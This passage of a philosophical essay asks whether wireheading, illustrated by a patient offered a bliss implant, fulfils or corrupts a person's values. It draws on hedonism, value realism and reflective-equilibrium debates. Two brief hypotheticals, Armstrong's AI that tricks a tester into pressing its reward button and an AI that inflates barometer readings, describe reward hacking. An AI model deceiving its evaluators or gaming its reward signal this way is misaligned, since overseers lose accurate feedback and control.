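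The case for pleasure depends on premise 4, and the case against everything else depends on premise 5. Premise 4 claims both that introspection is reliable about what experiences are like and that it reveals their goodness. The first claim is plausible enough, at least for simple matters such as whether you are in severe pain. Most of the disagreement is about the second.

### From "this feels good" to "there ought to be more of it"

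In a dialogue by Carlsmith, a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, agrees that pleasure feels good and that nobody could be wrong about how it feels. When the hedonist concludes that pleasure is therefore good, the nihilist replies that he only said it *feels* good. He was describing an experience, and he hasn't agreed that anyone has a reason to produce more of it. The comparison with the lemon seems to help the nihilist, because nobody who notices that yellow is bright concludes that there ought to be more brightness.

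Carlsmith thinks the realist has a problem whatever goodness turns out to be. If it is something over and above all the natural facts, including facts about feelings, then introspection doesn't reach it, and we would have exactly the same feelings if this extra property belonged to eating bricks. If goodness is just one of the natural facts, the realist has to explain why it is pleasantness and not something else, and introspection can't tell us that. Carlsmith grants that our conviction that pleasure is good is unusually strong, but he thinks it has no special source that other convictions lack.

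Rawlette would deny that feelings and reasons are this separate. She suggests that a scientist who listed every quality of human experience would find two that can be described only as good and bad, so an accurate description would already contain a value judgement. She also cites Paul Brand, a doctor who treated leprosy patients whose disease had numbed their hands and feet. He gave them gloves and socks with sensors that warned them when they were injuring themselves, but they ignored the warnings. When his team made the device cause pain in a part of the body that could still feel, the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that the mind needs a signal that moves us to act by how it feels, and that pain is one.

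Brand's experience shows that pain motivates people in a way that a mere warning doesn't. But being motivated to do something is different from having a good reason to do it. Olds's rats crossed an electrified grid to get brain stimulation that, if Berridge is right, may have given them little pleasure. If strong motivation were enough to show that something is good, then craving something would also show that it is good.

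In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu gives a different argument that pleasure is good. It has three premises: good things are those that should please every possible being with moral feelings; a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate; and a feeling that everyone could have is accurate when it resembles what it is about, as your sadness for a sad friend resembles hers. Hope is pleasant, so hope for pleasure is accurate. Everyone should therefore hope for pleasure, which makes pleasure good.

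The third premise is the hardest to accept. Some feelings are accurate when they resemble their objects, but fear of a falling rock can be accurate although the rock feels nothing. If Mara hopes to find out how a disease spreads, it would be strange to call her hope inaccurate just because knowledge isn't a pleasant feeling. Sinhababu argues that no other natural standard could give every possible being the same thing to hope for. This supports his standard only for someone who already believes that there is one thing for every possible being to hope for.

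### Gloor's two claims

The researcher Lukas Gloor agrees that pleasure is good in the modest sense that, other things being equal, nobody has grounds to object to it, and we often come to want it. Wireheading's defenders need stronger claims for their case. They must show that it is a mistake not to value every pleasure and that more pleasure is always better than less. If they hold that only pleasure matters, they must also show that no state of mind without it can be desirable in itself. These claims are about how to treat pleasure in every part of life, and Gloor doesn't see how attending to a pleasant feeling could establish them.

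Gloor offers himself as a counterexample. If he had to work hard to gain millions of years of happy life, he wouldn't be motivated to do it. He would prefer a short, easy life, provided nobody else's life was at stake. He says this isn't laziness, because he does work hard for other people. He also doesn't think pleasure feels different to him than it does to hedonists. He suspects that hedonists find pleasure worth pursuing without limit, and then mistake this reaction for part of the pleasure.

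He also suspects some of them have another motive. A realist wants a theory that every careful thinker could accept, and since people's intuitions differ so much, a very simple theory like hedonism looks like the best candidate. But this counts in favour of hedonism only if we already assume one theory is right for everyone. Gloor thinks Sinhababu's argument depends on this assumption. Many anti-realists would reject its first premise, that one side in every basic moral disagreement is wrong, and Sinhababu says openly that he assumes they are mistaken.

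Realists can reply that Gloor's lack of motivation proves nothing, because people are often unmoved by things that are good. According to Rawlette, how good a situation is depends on what people feel in it, not on what others feel when they imagine it. Sinhababu expects hedonism to feel wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same after you have learned how it works. He says people have been wrong about morality so often that the truth would probably feel wrong to us whatever it was.

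These replies show that hedonism could be true even though many thoughtful people reject it. But they could defend almost any other theory equally well. Someone who believed that only knowledge was good could also say that the truth was bound to feel wrong to the rest of us. So the realist's positive case still depends on introspection, and Gloor and the hedonists seem to examine the same kind of feeling and draw different conclusions.

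### Could friendship and understanding be good as well?

The bliss implant would deprive Mara of her friends and her chance to learn anything. Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, a defender of the implant must also show that friendship and learning are not good in themselves, or at least that the pleasure outweighs them.

In his first paper, Sinhababu concludes that we should doubt, but not deny, that anything other than pleasure is good. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he goes further and concludes that "pleasure is probably the only good thing". This stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a reliable way to detect other goods. If you can measure a parcel's temperature but not its weight, you shouldn't conclude that it weighs nothing.

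The difference matters to Mara. If friendship is not good in itself, she loses nothing of value by giving it up except the pleasure it brings and any usefulness she has to other people. If she merely can't tell whether it is good in itself, she would be giving up something that might be valuable for pleasure, which certainly is. A defender of the implant could answer that these doubts cancel out because friendship might just as well be bad in itself, though few people who have had friends will find that as likely.

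Nearly everyone agrees that some things besides pleasure are good, which might be evidence that they are. Sinhababu replies that such agreement can have other causes. Perhaps every culture teaches that people should look after their elderly parents, but parents are in charge of bringing up children, which would explain the teaching whether or not it is true. He is right that agreement can arise this way. A similar cause is harder to find for the belief that friendship is good, although evolution may have favoured people who held it.

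Carlsmith tests the privileged position of pleasure with a story. Phoebe is a physicist who loves her family and her research, and she has signed a notarised statement that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her, puts her in a machine where she will be happier, and leaves an android in her place so that her family won't notice. Wendell, who is in a hot bath across the street and can see through walls, is sure that Allan has done something terribly wrong. A hedonist could say that Wendell knows the goodness of his bath directly but can't inspect the wrongness of Allan's act in the same way. But Wendell directly knows only how the bath feels. He makes a further judgement when he calls that feeling good, just as he does when he calls Allan's act wrong. Unless we already accept a definition like Rawlette's, it is unclear why he should trust only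 one of these judgements.

Gloor gives a gentler example, in which everyone is about to enter a machine that will give them the best possible experiences. Two people in the queues were separated eleven years ago after promising to spend their lives looking for each other. They searched for ten years, and each now believes the other is dead. They are a few kilometres apart, minutes from entering machines in which each will have a blissful reunion with a copy of the other. Hedonism seems to imply that someone who knows this should not tell them, since the artificial reunions will come sooner and feel at least as good. Gloor says only that telling them would be defensible, which is enough for his argument against the claim that everyone who disagrees with hedonism is making a mistake.

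One of his readers defended hedonism by imagining a world of tables and rocks in which nobody feels anything. The reader argued that such a world wouldn't matter, however much truth or order it contained. Friendship and contact with reality matter only where somebody has feelings, on this view, so people who think these things are good in themselves are probably confusing them with the feelings that accompany them. As another reader replied, this shows only that value requires conscious experience, not that experience is the only thing of value. Mara's friendships might be worth a great deal in a world with feeling, even if they would be worth nothing in a world without it.

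Value realism doesn't support wireheading, then, unless pleasure is the only real good or far outweighs the others. A realist who thought friendship was good in itself would say that the bliss implant deprives Mara of something important, even after she has stopped noticing the loss.

### Can we trust a belief that evolution gave us?

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that evolution is a problem for every kind of value realism. People care about their children, for example, partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If this process had nothing to do with what is really good, our judgements about value could be right only by luck. Street thinks it is poor science to claim instead that evolution gave us the ability to detect what is really good, because judging that children matter helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not the judgement was true.

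Street argues that pain isn't an exception, even though it seems bad by its very nature. If a sensation can be pain even when the creature that has it doesn't mind it, then a man with a broken leg could take a drug that makes him enjoy the pain, and it is hard to believe that the sensation would still be bad for him. If a sensation is pain only when the creature minds it, then what makes pain bad is at least partly the creature's attitude, which conflicts with the realist view that value doesn't depend on our attitudes. She says that a parallel argument applies to pleasure.

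Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, replies that Street conflates disliking a sensation, being moved to stop it, and judging that it is bad. A mouse can dislike being hurt without judging anything. Realists say that value is independent of our judgements, but leading realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never claimed that pain would be bad without the dislike. Defining pain to include the dislike still gives realists the result they wanted, which is that a man who is in pain and sincerely says it isn't bad is usually wrong.

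Skarsaune also explains how evolution might have led us towards the truth without giving us a special ability to detect it. Evolution made us enjoy food, company and our children's welfare, and we came to value these things because we enjoyed them. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then most of what we came to value this way is good, because it is pleasant. If it isn't, a huge number of our ordinary judgements are false, including the belief that we have more reason to eat food we like than food we dislike. But those judgements would then be false whatever theory we hold, so this implication is no objection to realism.

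This is a good defence of realism, but it does little to support the case for wireheading. Skarsaune argues only that realism survives Street's argument whether or not pleasure is good. He also says he doesn't think pleasure and pain are the only things that are good or bad.

Sinhababu's reply would favour pleasure over everything else. He argues that animals need to know what they are experiencing to learn about their surroundings, so evolution favoured reliable introspection, and our belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of it. This would explain why we are good at telling pleasure from pain, but an animal that could tell them apart and avoided pain would survive just as well whether or not there ought to be less pain in the world. The reply works only if noticing how pleasure feels already amounts to noticing that it is good, which the nihilist does not accept.

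Even if Street is right, the wirehead's bliss may still have value. Street thinks pleasure's value depends on the person's attitude toward the feeling, and Mara would like what she was feeling. But if Mara has thought carefully about everything she cares about and still refuses, then on Street's view the pleasure gives her no reason to accept.

### What Mara could be wrong about

Suppose that Rawlette is right and pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself. Then Mara is mistaken if she believes that her friendships are good in themselves, but she may never have believed this. Plenty of people care intensely about whether their football team wins without thinking that a win has any value apart from the enjoyment it gives. Mara wants to see her friends and to understand the world, and the bliss implant would prevent her from doing either, whichever theory of what is good is correct.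 Sinhababu's doubts about people's moral beliefs don't affect this either, because "I care about my friends" is not a moral belief.

An exception is that Mara might want above all to have whatever is really good, and care about her friends only because she believes friendship is good. If she then learned that only pleasure was good, the implant would serve the value that mattered most to her. A judge could test for this by asking whether she would still want to see her friends if someone proved that friendship had no value in itself. If she wouldn't, realism could help to show that the implant fulfils her values, but only because of what the judge had learned about her.

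Realism could also change the answers to the other two questions, about what is good for her and what ought to be done, though not necessarily in the clinic's favour. Rawlette argues that anyone's pleasure gives everyone a reason to promote it. One of her grounds is that a person is only a web of connected experiences, desires and beliefs, so it makes no deep difference whose pleasure it is. On this view the judge needn't decide whether the wirehead is still Mara, because the bliss would be worth the same if she were a stranger. But the happiness Mara could bring to other people would also count, and she can bring them none while the current takes up all her attention.

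Rawlette gives similar reasons for staying out of the experience machine. Someone inside it can't help anybody, and can't do anything if the machine starts to go wrong. She thinks plugging in would look much less crazy only if machines could take care of everything without our intelligence or help. She also thinks people generally do better when others leave them to run their own lives, so a hedonist of her kind could tell the clinic to respect Mara's refusal.

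Sinhababu's version of realism is even less help to Mara in making her decision. On his account, goodness is a matter of what everyone should hope for, and morality doesn't work by giving people reasons for action. Mara could therefore agree that her bliss would be good without settling whether she had any reason to choose it.

The mood implant causes no such conflict. It would give her more of what the realist says is good, and she would keep the friendships and interests she herself cares about.

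A realist can consistently tell Mara that the bliss implant would be good for her even though she doesn't want it and it would leave two of her three values unfulfilled. Parents take a similar view when they bring a reluctant child to the dentist. But this is an argument for accepting the implant despite what she values, so it can't also show that the implant gives her what she valued all along.

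## Is there a fact about what an agent really values?

Someone who doubts that anything is good in itself can still say that the bliss implant would leave two of Mara's values unfulfilled. That looks like an ordinary factual claim about Mara, like the claim that she is left-handed or afraid of dogs. If it is, the fulfilment view and the corruption view are rival descriptions of her, and they can't both be right. But two judges could agree about everything Mara has ever said, done and felt, and still disagree about what she really values, and it is then hard to say which fact one of them has got wrong.

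### Why it looks like a fact

People's values explain what they do. Suppose Mara gives up a holiday to sit beside a friend who is unconscious in hospital and will never know she came. She can't be there for the pleasure of his company, but the visit makes sense if she cares about him. If she does, she will probably also refuse a pill that would stop her worrying but do nothing for him. Someone who thought she cared only about how she felt would expect her to take it, and her choice would show which prediction was wrong.

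People also misreport their values, which they could hardly do if there were nothing to misreport. A man may sincerely say that he values great novels but read them only on trains, where other people can see the cover. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who do research on artificial intelligence, point out that we often talk as if we had beliefs about our own values. People say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they pursued for years was only a social script. (When Sotala claimed that nobody can be mistaken about wanting something, he meant "want" in a narrower sense.)

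Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain, like Everitt and Hutter's chess program, treats reward as evidence of what it values. In their example, someone eats a Mexican dish called escamoles, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. He then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of them. Later he reflects that the thought of eating any insect would have disgusted him, whatever he valued, so he partly discounts the disgust as evidence of what he values.

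*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) explains what these beliefs could be about, using the example of a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. A computer generated the pictures, so there is no squirgle anywhere else. Viewers can still predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, and may discover a scratch they hadn't noticed. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that the pictures are easier to describe and predict as pictures of a single object. Similarly, a person's values are a thing to the extent that her brain's reward signals are easier to describe and predict as the products of one consistent way of valuing. Wentworth and Lorell accept that whether a person's rewards fit such a pattern is an empirical question. If they didn't, a sceptic about that person's values would be right.

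This kind of fact doesn't require a list of Mara's values stored in her brain. Her brain may well represent how much reward she expects from an action and how rewarding an outcome is in itself. But Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither representation is all of what a person values. A scanner that could read both would give the judge useful evidence, but not enough to settle the case.

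### Smart's electrode operator

J. J. C. Smart had already given a reason to think that some disagreements about wireheading are not about facts. In his defence of utilitarianism in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Smart, who had read about Olds and Milner's rats, imagined a bald man of the future with several electrodes in his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. To remove the practical objections, he supposed that the man does his full share of work during the day, spends a few hours at the switch in the evening, and suffers no after-effects. Smart had no doubt that this man would be contented and enjoying himself, but wondered whether we should call him happy.

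Smart thought we hesitate to become electrode operators because the prospect doesn't make us contented now, even though we would be contented once we became them. Normally the two go together. Smart had once experienced the reverse when he bought a cable car ticket. He knew he would soon wish he hadn't, but he would still have been annoyed if he had been refused one.

Smart concluded from this that "happy" is mainly a descriptive word but also expresses the speaker's attitude. It would be absurd to call a man happy if he was always in pain. But Smart thought that a speaker who calls him happy must also be contented at the thought of the man's state of mind, and of being in it themselves if they had the chance. Two utilitarians could therefore agree about everything the electrode operator felt and still disagree about whether to aim for a world of people like him. Smart says this would be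 "simply an ultimate difference in attitude".

One of Smart's examples is a problem for this account. He imagines a universe whose only inhabitant is a sadist who wrongly believes that other people are being tortured, and is delighted. Smart thinks this universe is better than one in which the inhabitant is sad about the imaginary torture, and expects G. E. Moore to disagree. But he says Moore would call the sadist happy. Moore could hardly be contented at the thought of the sadist's state of mind, let alone of sharing it, so it must be possible to call someone happy without approving. People do this when they say that a neighbour is perfectly happy but they would hate to live like him.

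Smart is also too confident that the operator enjoys himself. Borrowing an idea from Gilbert Ryle, he says that people enjoy themselves to the extent that they want to be doing what they are doing and don't want to be doing anything else. On this definition, the woman who stimulated her thalamus all day in the 1986 case was probably enjoying herself a great deal, despite her anxiety and thirst. The definition rules out the possibility that someone could want only the stimulation yet get little pleasure from it.

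Psychologists have since tested whether people use the word "happy" as Smart thought. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues wrote stories about people who nearly always felt good, rarely felt bad and were very satisfied with their lives. In one version of a story, a nurse feels this way because she gives vitamins to sick children, and in another because she poisons them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person was happy. Among the 269 who read a single story, the average was 6.34 for morally good people and 5.44 for morally bad ones. Morality also influenced researchers who study happiness.

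Kneer and Haybron, in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, suggest instead that participants didn't fully believe the stories, because they assumed that anyone so wicked must be suffering inner turmoil. Either way, participants still rated the bad people's happiness well above the midpoint of 4, so many must have agreed that a person was happy while disapproving of what made her happy.

These experiments also offer little help with Smart's own case, since his electrode operator does nothing wicked. We hesitate to call him happy because his pleasures are simple. But Phillips and colleagues found evidence that moral value is the only kind of value that is part of what people mean by "happy". *Happiness is From the Soul* reports that a person's moral character affected whether children and adults called the person happy, but the person's intelligence did not. So if people are reluctant to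 call a harmless wirehead happy, it is probably not because they have a low opinion of his pleasures.

Even if Smart were right about "happy", his argument would leave open whether there is a fact about what Mara values. He treats it as ordinary psychology that we don't now want to be electrode operators but would be contented if we became them. He also says at the start that he is assuming, without trying to prove it, that people's ultimate ethical principles depend on their attitudes.

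The word "really" may cause the problem he was worried about, though. A person who dislikes casinos will readily say that a gambler doesn't really value gambling, but hardly anyone tells a food bank volunteer that she doesn't really value helping. If we use the word this way, a judge who says the implant gives Mara what she really values may be both describing her psychology and recommending the implant.

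### Definitions that decide the matter in advance

Definitions of wireheading can contain a hidden judgment in the same way. Anja Heinisch wanted a definition that captured people's intuitions and cleared up the confusion. She defines an agent as wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, which depends on how the world is, and a substitute utility, which it calculates from its own model of the world. Agents use substitutes because calculating true utility would take too much work. For example, an animal might judge how nourishing a food is by its sweetness. If it found a supply of saccharin and ate nothing else, it would be exploiting the gap. Heinisch calls the result "counterfeit utility".

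If we accept this definition, the corruption view is trivially true, because wireheading can never give agents what they truly value. But we still don't know whether Mara is wireheading. If her true utility were her own pleasure, the bliss implant would exploit no gap and wouldn't count as wireheading. Heinisch also describes stimulation of the pleasure centre as a substitute measure for genetic fitness. If fitness were the true goal, a couple using contraception would also count as wireheads.

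David Pearce objected to the word "counterfeit". He pointed out that nerve damage can cause pain that doesn't warn of anything, yet nobody thinks this pain is fake or any less bad, and he asked why bliss that signals nothing should be any less good. His reply is strong as a point about how the bliss feels. But the pain can still mislead, since a patient with nerve pain in her hand would be wrong to conclude that something was cutting it. Likewise, Mara's implant would give her real pleasure, but that pleasure could be worthless as evidence that her friends were well. "Counterfeit" would fit only if she or someone else mistook the pleasure for the other things she cares about.

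Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argues that there is no natural category of wireheading. Suppose a company invites someone to test its AI, which gets its reward when the tester presses a button to signal that the AI is behaving well. The AI tricks the tester into pressing the button. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. Now suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the company only wanted the button pressed so that the inspector would leave. The same software, behaving in the same way, has now done what the company wanted. Armstrong concludes that behaviour counts as wireheading only relative to a goal.

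One reader extended this to heroin. To the person taking it, the reader said, heroin feels like getting what you want, and it looks like wireheading only to someone who judges the addict's values. Armstrong mainly agreed, but replied that addicts sometimes prefer not to have heroin. He described himself as a milder sort of addict, who couldn't leave the news alone. He had done things while knowing before, during and after that he didn't want to do them, so he could tell without an outside observer that something had gone wrong.

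His reply shows why a verdict can be relative to a goal without being a matter of opinion. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, but once we have chosen the lock, there is a fact about whether the key fits it. In the story about the inspector, we need to know what the company wanted. In Mara's case the relevant goals are her own, so the judge can't choose goals to get a preferred answer.

Defining wireheading by how it produces pleasure leaves open whether it fulfils or corrupts an agent's values, but the word "values" is still ambiguous. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* objects that the phrase doesn't specify whose preferences it means, whether it means their preferences now or after reflection, or whether it means something morally good instead. A reply from November 2025, *the ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, argues that a noncommittal word is useful when the question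 is how minds pursue any goal at all, because it keeps people from arguing about which goals are best. That may help in research, but the judge in Mara's case has to decide whether to measure the implant against what she values today or what she would value after thinking it over.

### What would be left after reflection

Those two standards could give very different answers. Yudkowsky argued that human values are too complex for any simple rule or short list of rules to capture, because evolution gave us many separate motives. Wei Dai accepted that our motives are complex but questioned whether our values are. If a person's actual values are those she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, she might discard much of what she now seems to value as mere behaviour.

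A reader asked Dai whether he would really discard boredom or sympathy for other people. Dai thought he might. He got bored, but he saw no clear reason to turn the feeling into a preference, and he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. He traced his dislike of a future in which everyone happily repeats the same experience to an aversion to things that are too easy. That aversion seemed to come from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his values on that.

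Another reader thought simple values were very unlikely to begin with, because brains are full of accidental complexity and very few of the things they might value are simple. The reader compared expecting a simple summary to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and arrange itself in a grid. Dai replied that some of the complexity must be irrelevant. For example, people with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random, but nobody would list cursing among their values. He was surely right about that, though the example doesn't help with desires that people are glad to have.

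A third reader suggested that many complex values would survive because people who hold them want to keep them. A mother who wants to protect her children will also want to avoid becoming someone who doesn't. But somebody pointed out that beliefs can also make people want to keep them, and we don't usually think that is a good reason to do so.

Dai then said that "discard" was the wrong word. On his view, people start with intuitions and have to create preferences from them, so the burden of proof shifts to including each possible value. If Mara asks why she should give up each desire, she will probably keep valuing her friends and her reading. But if she asks why she should adopt each one, she may find no reason to adopt any, except perhaps the desire for pleasure, which can seem to need no further reason. She could therefore start with the same desires and information and end up with different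 values, depending on which question she asks.

The reader who had asked about boredom noticed that the outcome of the process depended heavily on where people started. He said he would start by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would start by weakening his own, so they could end up with very different values. Dai agreed and added that this could happen through ordinary thinking, without anyone altering their brain.

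This is a good reason to doubt that all human beings would come to agree about wireheading, but not yet a reason to doubt that there is a fact about what each of them values. Dai and his critic have different attitudes to their own desires, and those attitudes are part of what each of them is like. There would be no such fact only if the same person could reach either conclusion, so that Mara would end up wanting the implant if she started thinking about it on a Monday and refusing it if she started on a Tuesday.

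Simplicity may not break the tie between sets of values, even though scientists use it to choose between theories that fit the data. One reader objected that the usual arguments for simplicity apply to facts and not to values. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people who don't believe in an objective ethical truth, for whom ethics is like drawing a map when there is no territory. Simple theories may be a better guide to the truth where there is a truth to find, but it is unclear why Mara should want her values to have a short description. Simplicity could help a psychologist describe what she values now, but it gives her no reason to stop valuing something.

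### Choosing how to reflect

Carlsmith has also examined the idea that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He compares people to an imaginary paperclip-making robot whose goal is written in one place in its program. We could read that goal, and make the robot cleverer without changing it. People have no goal written in one place, only desires, habits and feelings that often conflict. So a process that idealises Mara has to settle what she wants as well as make her better at getting it, and different processes may settle it differently.

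In one of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She might consider the book brainwashing now, but if she read it she would think it had opened her eyes. In another example, people who spend time in bliss-producing machines come to think that such time is the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. A version of Mara who had tried the machine might well accept the implant, while one who hadn't might refuse it. The judge can't determine which version is her ideal self by learning more about the machine.

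The judge could ask Mara which process she would trust. But she may have no settled opinion, and if she does, it isn't obvious why her opinion about methods should outrank her love for her friends. The judge could instead ask which process an idealised Mara would trust, but that assumes we already know how to idealise her. A process can also pass this test too easily, since brainwashing can make people approve of the brainwashing.

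Carlsmith points out that even if there is no single ideal version of a person, the possible versions may agree about a lot. Hardly any of the possible versions of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake by his own standards. Similarly, it is hard to imagine a version of Mara who, after careful thought, wants an electrode that gives her only craving. If nearly every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same answer, the judge doesn't have to choose between them.

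Where they disagree, Carlsmith thinks that people have to choose for themselves, and that the choice partly creates their values. A friend worried that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self. On this view, when Mara thinks about the implant and decides that she will be someone who stays with her friends, she is partly creating that value, not only reporting a fact that was already there. That would make it harder for the clinic to tell her that she is wrong about her values, but it also means that there may have been no answer for the judge to find before she decided.

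### When the implant changes the evidence

Wentworth and Lorell's theory seems to offer a way to find the answer without idealising anyone, by looking for the values that best explain Mara's rewards. The theory needs to explain how she could tell whether her values had changed or something had interfered with her rewards. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* returns to the television. If the squirgle slowly turns into a different squirgle, the thing on the screen has changed. If half the screen suddenly goes blue, viewers will assume the television has broken. Wentworth and Lorell compare ageing and pregnancy to a new squirgle, because both change the body's rewards for a long time, and a drug rush to the blue screen.

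The bliss implant is permanent and would physically change Mara's rewards for decades, as ageing does. By that standard it would change her values, even though it may look like an obvious case of a blue screen. A one-day trial would only interfere with the signal. It is odd that the same current should count as interference if it lasts a day but as a change in values if it lasts for decades. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that we already know drugs and electrodes are standard ways of interfering with reward, but this would not persuade people who would welcome the implant, because they don't agree that it is interference. A commenter made a similar objection about drugs, noting that some users say a drug is wonderful and that they value it.

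Another reader gave the example of a person who loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill. We can say that illness disrupts her reward signals, or that what she values is singing while healthy. Both descriptions fit everything she has ever felt. We could check a television picture of a real object by looking at the object, but here there is no object to check. This reader thought the same may be true of disagreements about the experience machine. Fiction has similar gaps. Harry Potter has a scar on his forehead, but if no book or film settles how many hairs he has on his head, there is no fact about the number.

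Wentworth replied that something can be useful and meaningful even if all possible evidence would leave us slightly uncertain about it. His example is the temperature of a gas. In a simple model, the particles' velocities in any one direction follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance proportional to the temperature. We can estimate the temperature from the average of the squared velocities, but with *n* particles the estimate will typically be wrong by a fraction of about √(2/*n*), which is 50 per cent for eight particles and 1 per cent for 20,000. Some uncertainty would remain even if we measured every particle and there were nothing else to measure.

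The gas example shows that some uncertainty is harmless. Mara's case is different because more days of ordinary friendship won't show whether she values her friends or the pleasure of seeing them, whereas more particles do improve the estimate of the temperature. If two judges still disagreed after seeing what she did in every case where those values would lead her to act differently, such as the visit to the unconscious friend, the gas example would give us no reason to expect their disagreement to be small.

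Wentworth also suggested that when two people interpret similar rewards differently, they do so because they started with different assumptions, which their brains must somehow contain. The reader who raised the singing example partly conceded this, since the way a person interprets her own rewards may itself depend on what she values. If so, the judge should use Mara's own assumptions. Perhaps she has always treated her feelings as information about her friends, and would consider a feeling that no friend had caused misleading. The question would then have an answer for her, even if the answer were different for someone with the same feelings but different assumptions.

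A reader proposed another thought experiment, in which you lose all reward signals. You no longer feel excitement, disgust or anything else, but you have a controller that lets you program your reactions back in, either roughly as they were or in some new form. The reader asked how your rewards could be evidence of your values if you had chosen those rewards yourself. They would be evidence of little except your choice. You would have to rely on your memory of what you used to care about, or decide afresh. Mara would be in a similar position if the clinic let her control the implant's settings and choose what made her happy.

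### Which disagreements about Mara have an answer

More evidence would settle many of the disagreements about Mara, including some that look philosophical. She may seem to have no stable values when she has only forgotten some of them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that people may not recall everything that matters to them when they make a judgement, especially if the setting doesn't encourage them to think hard. If Mara says yes to the implant in a waiting room and no after dinner with her friends, the judge should remind her of what she said each time and ask again. If her answers become consistent, there was probably a fact about what she values. The judge could also let her think the case through in different orders, starting one week with reasons to give up her desires and another week with reasons to keep them.

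It would help to record her reasons as well as her choices. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a list of preferences captures only the end result of someone's thinking, so it is hard to tell genuine progress from arbitrary change. It also warns that every method of finding out what people prefer assumes something about what is worth caring about. For example, if a clinic asked Mara to rate each life by how much she would enjoy it, the wording would already exclude her friends from consideration.

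Other disagreements depend on the choice of standard. One judge may measure the implant against what Mara values today, and another against what she would value after a year of reflection. They aren't contradicting each other, and they should say which standard they are using before they argue about the result. Once they agree on one, the question often becomes factual again. The choice needn't be arbitrary. A clinic seeks consent from Mara as she is now, so it has a good reason to start with her current values. A biographer asking whether her life had gone as she hoped might reasonably give more weight to values she had held for forty years than to those she held on the morning of the operation.

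Disagreement about the word "wireheading" is often of this kind too. Armstrong later imagined an AI that has to raise the air pressure and is rewarded based on barometer readings around the world. It would clearly be wireheading if it pumped air into a small dome around each barometer, but clearly not if it pumped air into one dome around the whole planet. If the small domes grew until they merged, there would be no exact point at which the wireheading stopped. This shows only that the word is vague, and nobody has to find that point to judge Mara's implant.

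Some questions about Mara may have no answer under any standard. She may care about both pleasure and friendship without there being an exact amount of pleasure that would make up for losing a friend. Her behaviour might not reveal this. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. He may have preferred Lisbon all along, he may have been unable to compare the two and picked one arbitrarily, or he may have found the choice hard and then talked himself into a preference. An observer who saw only the choice couldn't tell which. If Mara signs the clinic's form, the judge can't infer from her signature that she valued the implant most.

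But Mara may not need an exact answer. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) suggests that people who can't decide how to weigh two values should sometimes look more closely at their options. They may find one that is at least as good as the others in every respect, which would make the weights irrelevant, though such an option may not exist. Smart's electrode operator, who worked all day and used the current only in the evening, is an example. If Mara could use the bliss implant for an hour on evenings when she would otherwise watch television, with no after-effects, she would gain pleasure without losing time with her friends or her books. That would be better than her ordinary life however she weighed the three. It wouldn't settle whether she should leave the current on all day, and if nothing in her values ranks those two lives, the judge can't discover a ranking by asking her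 more questions.
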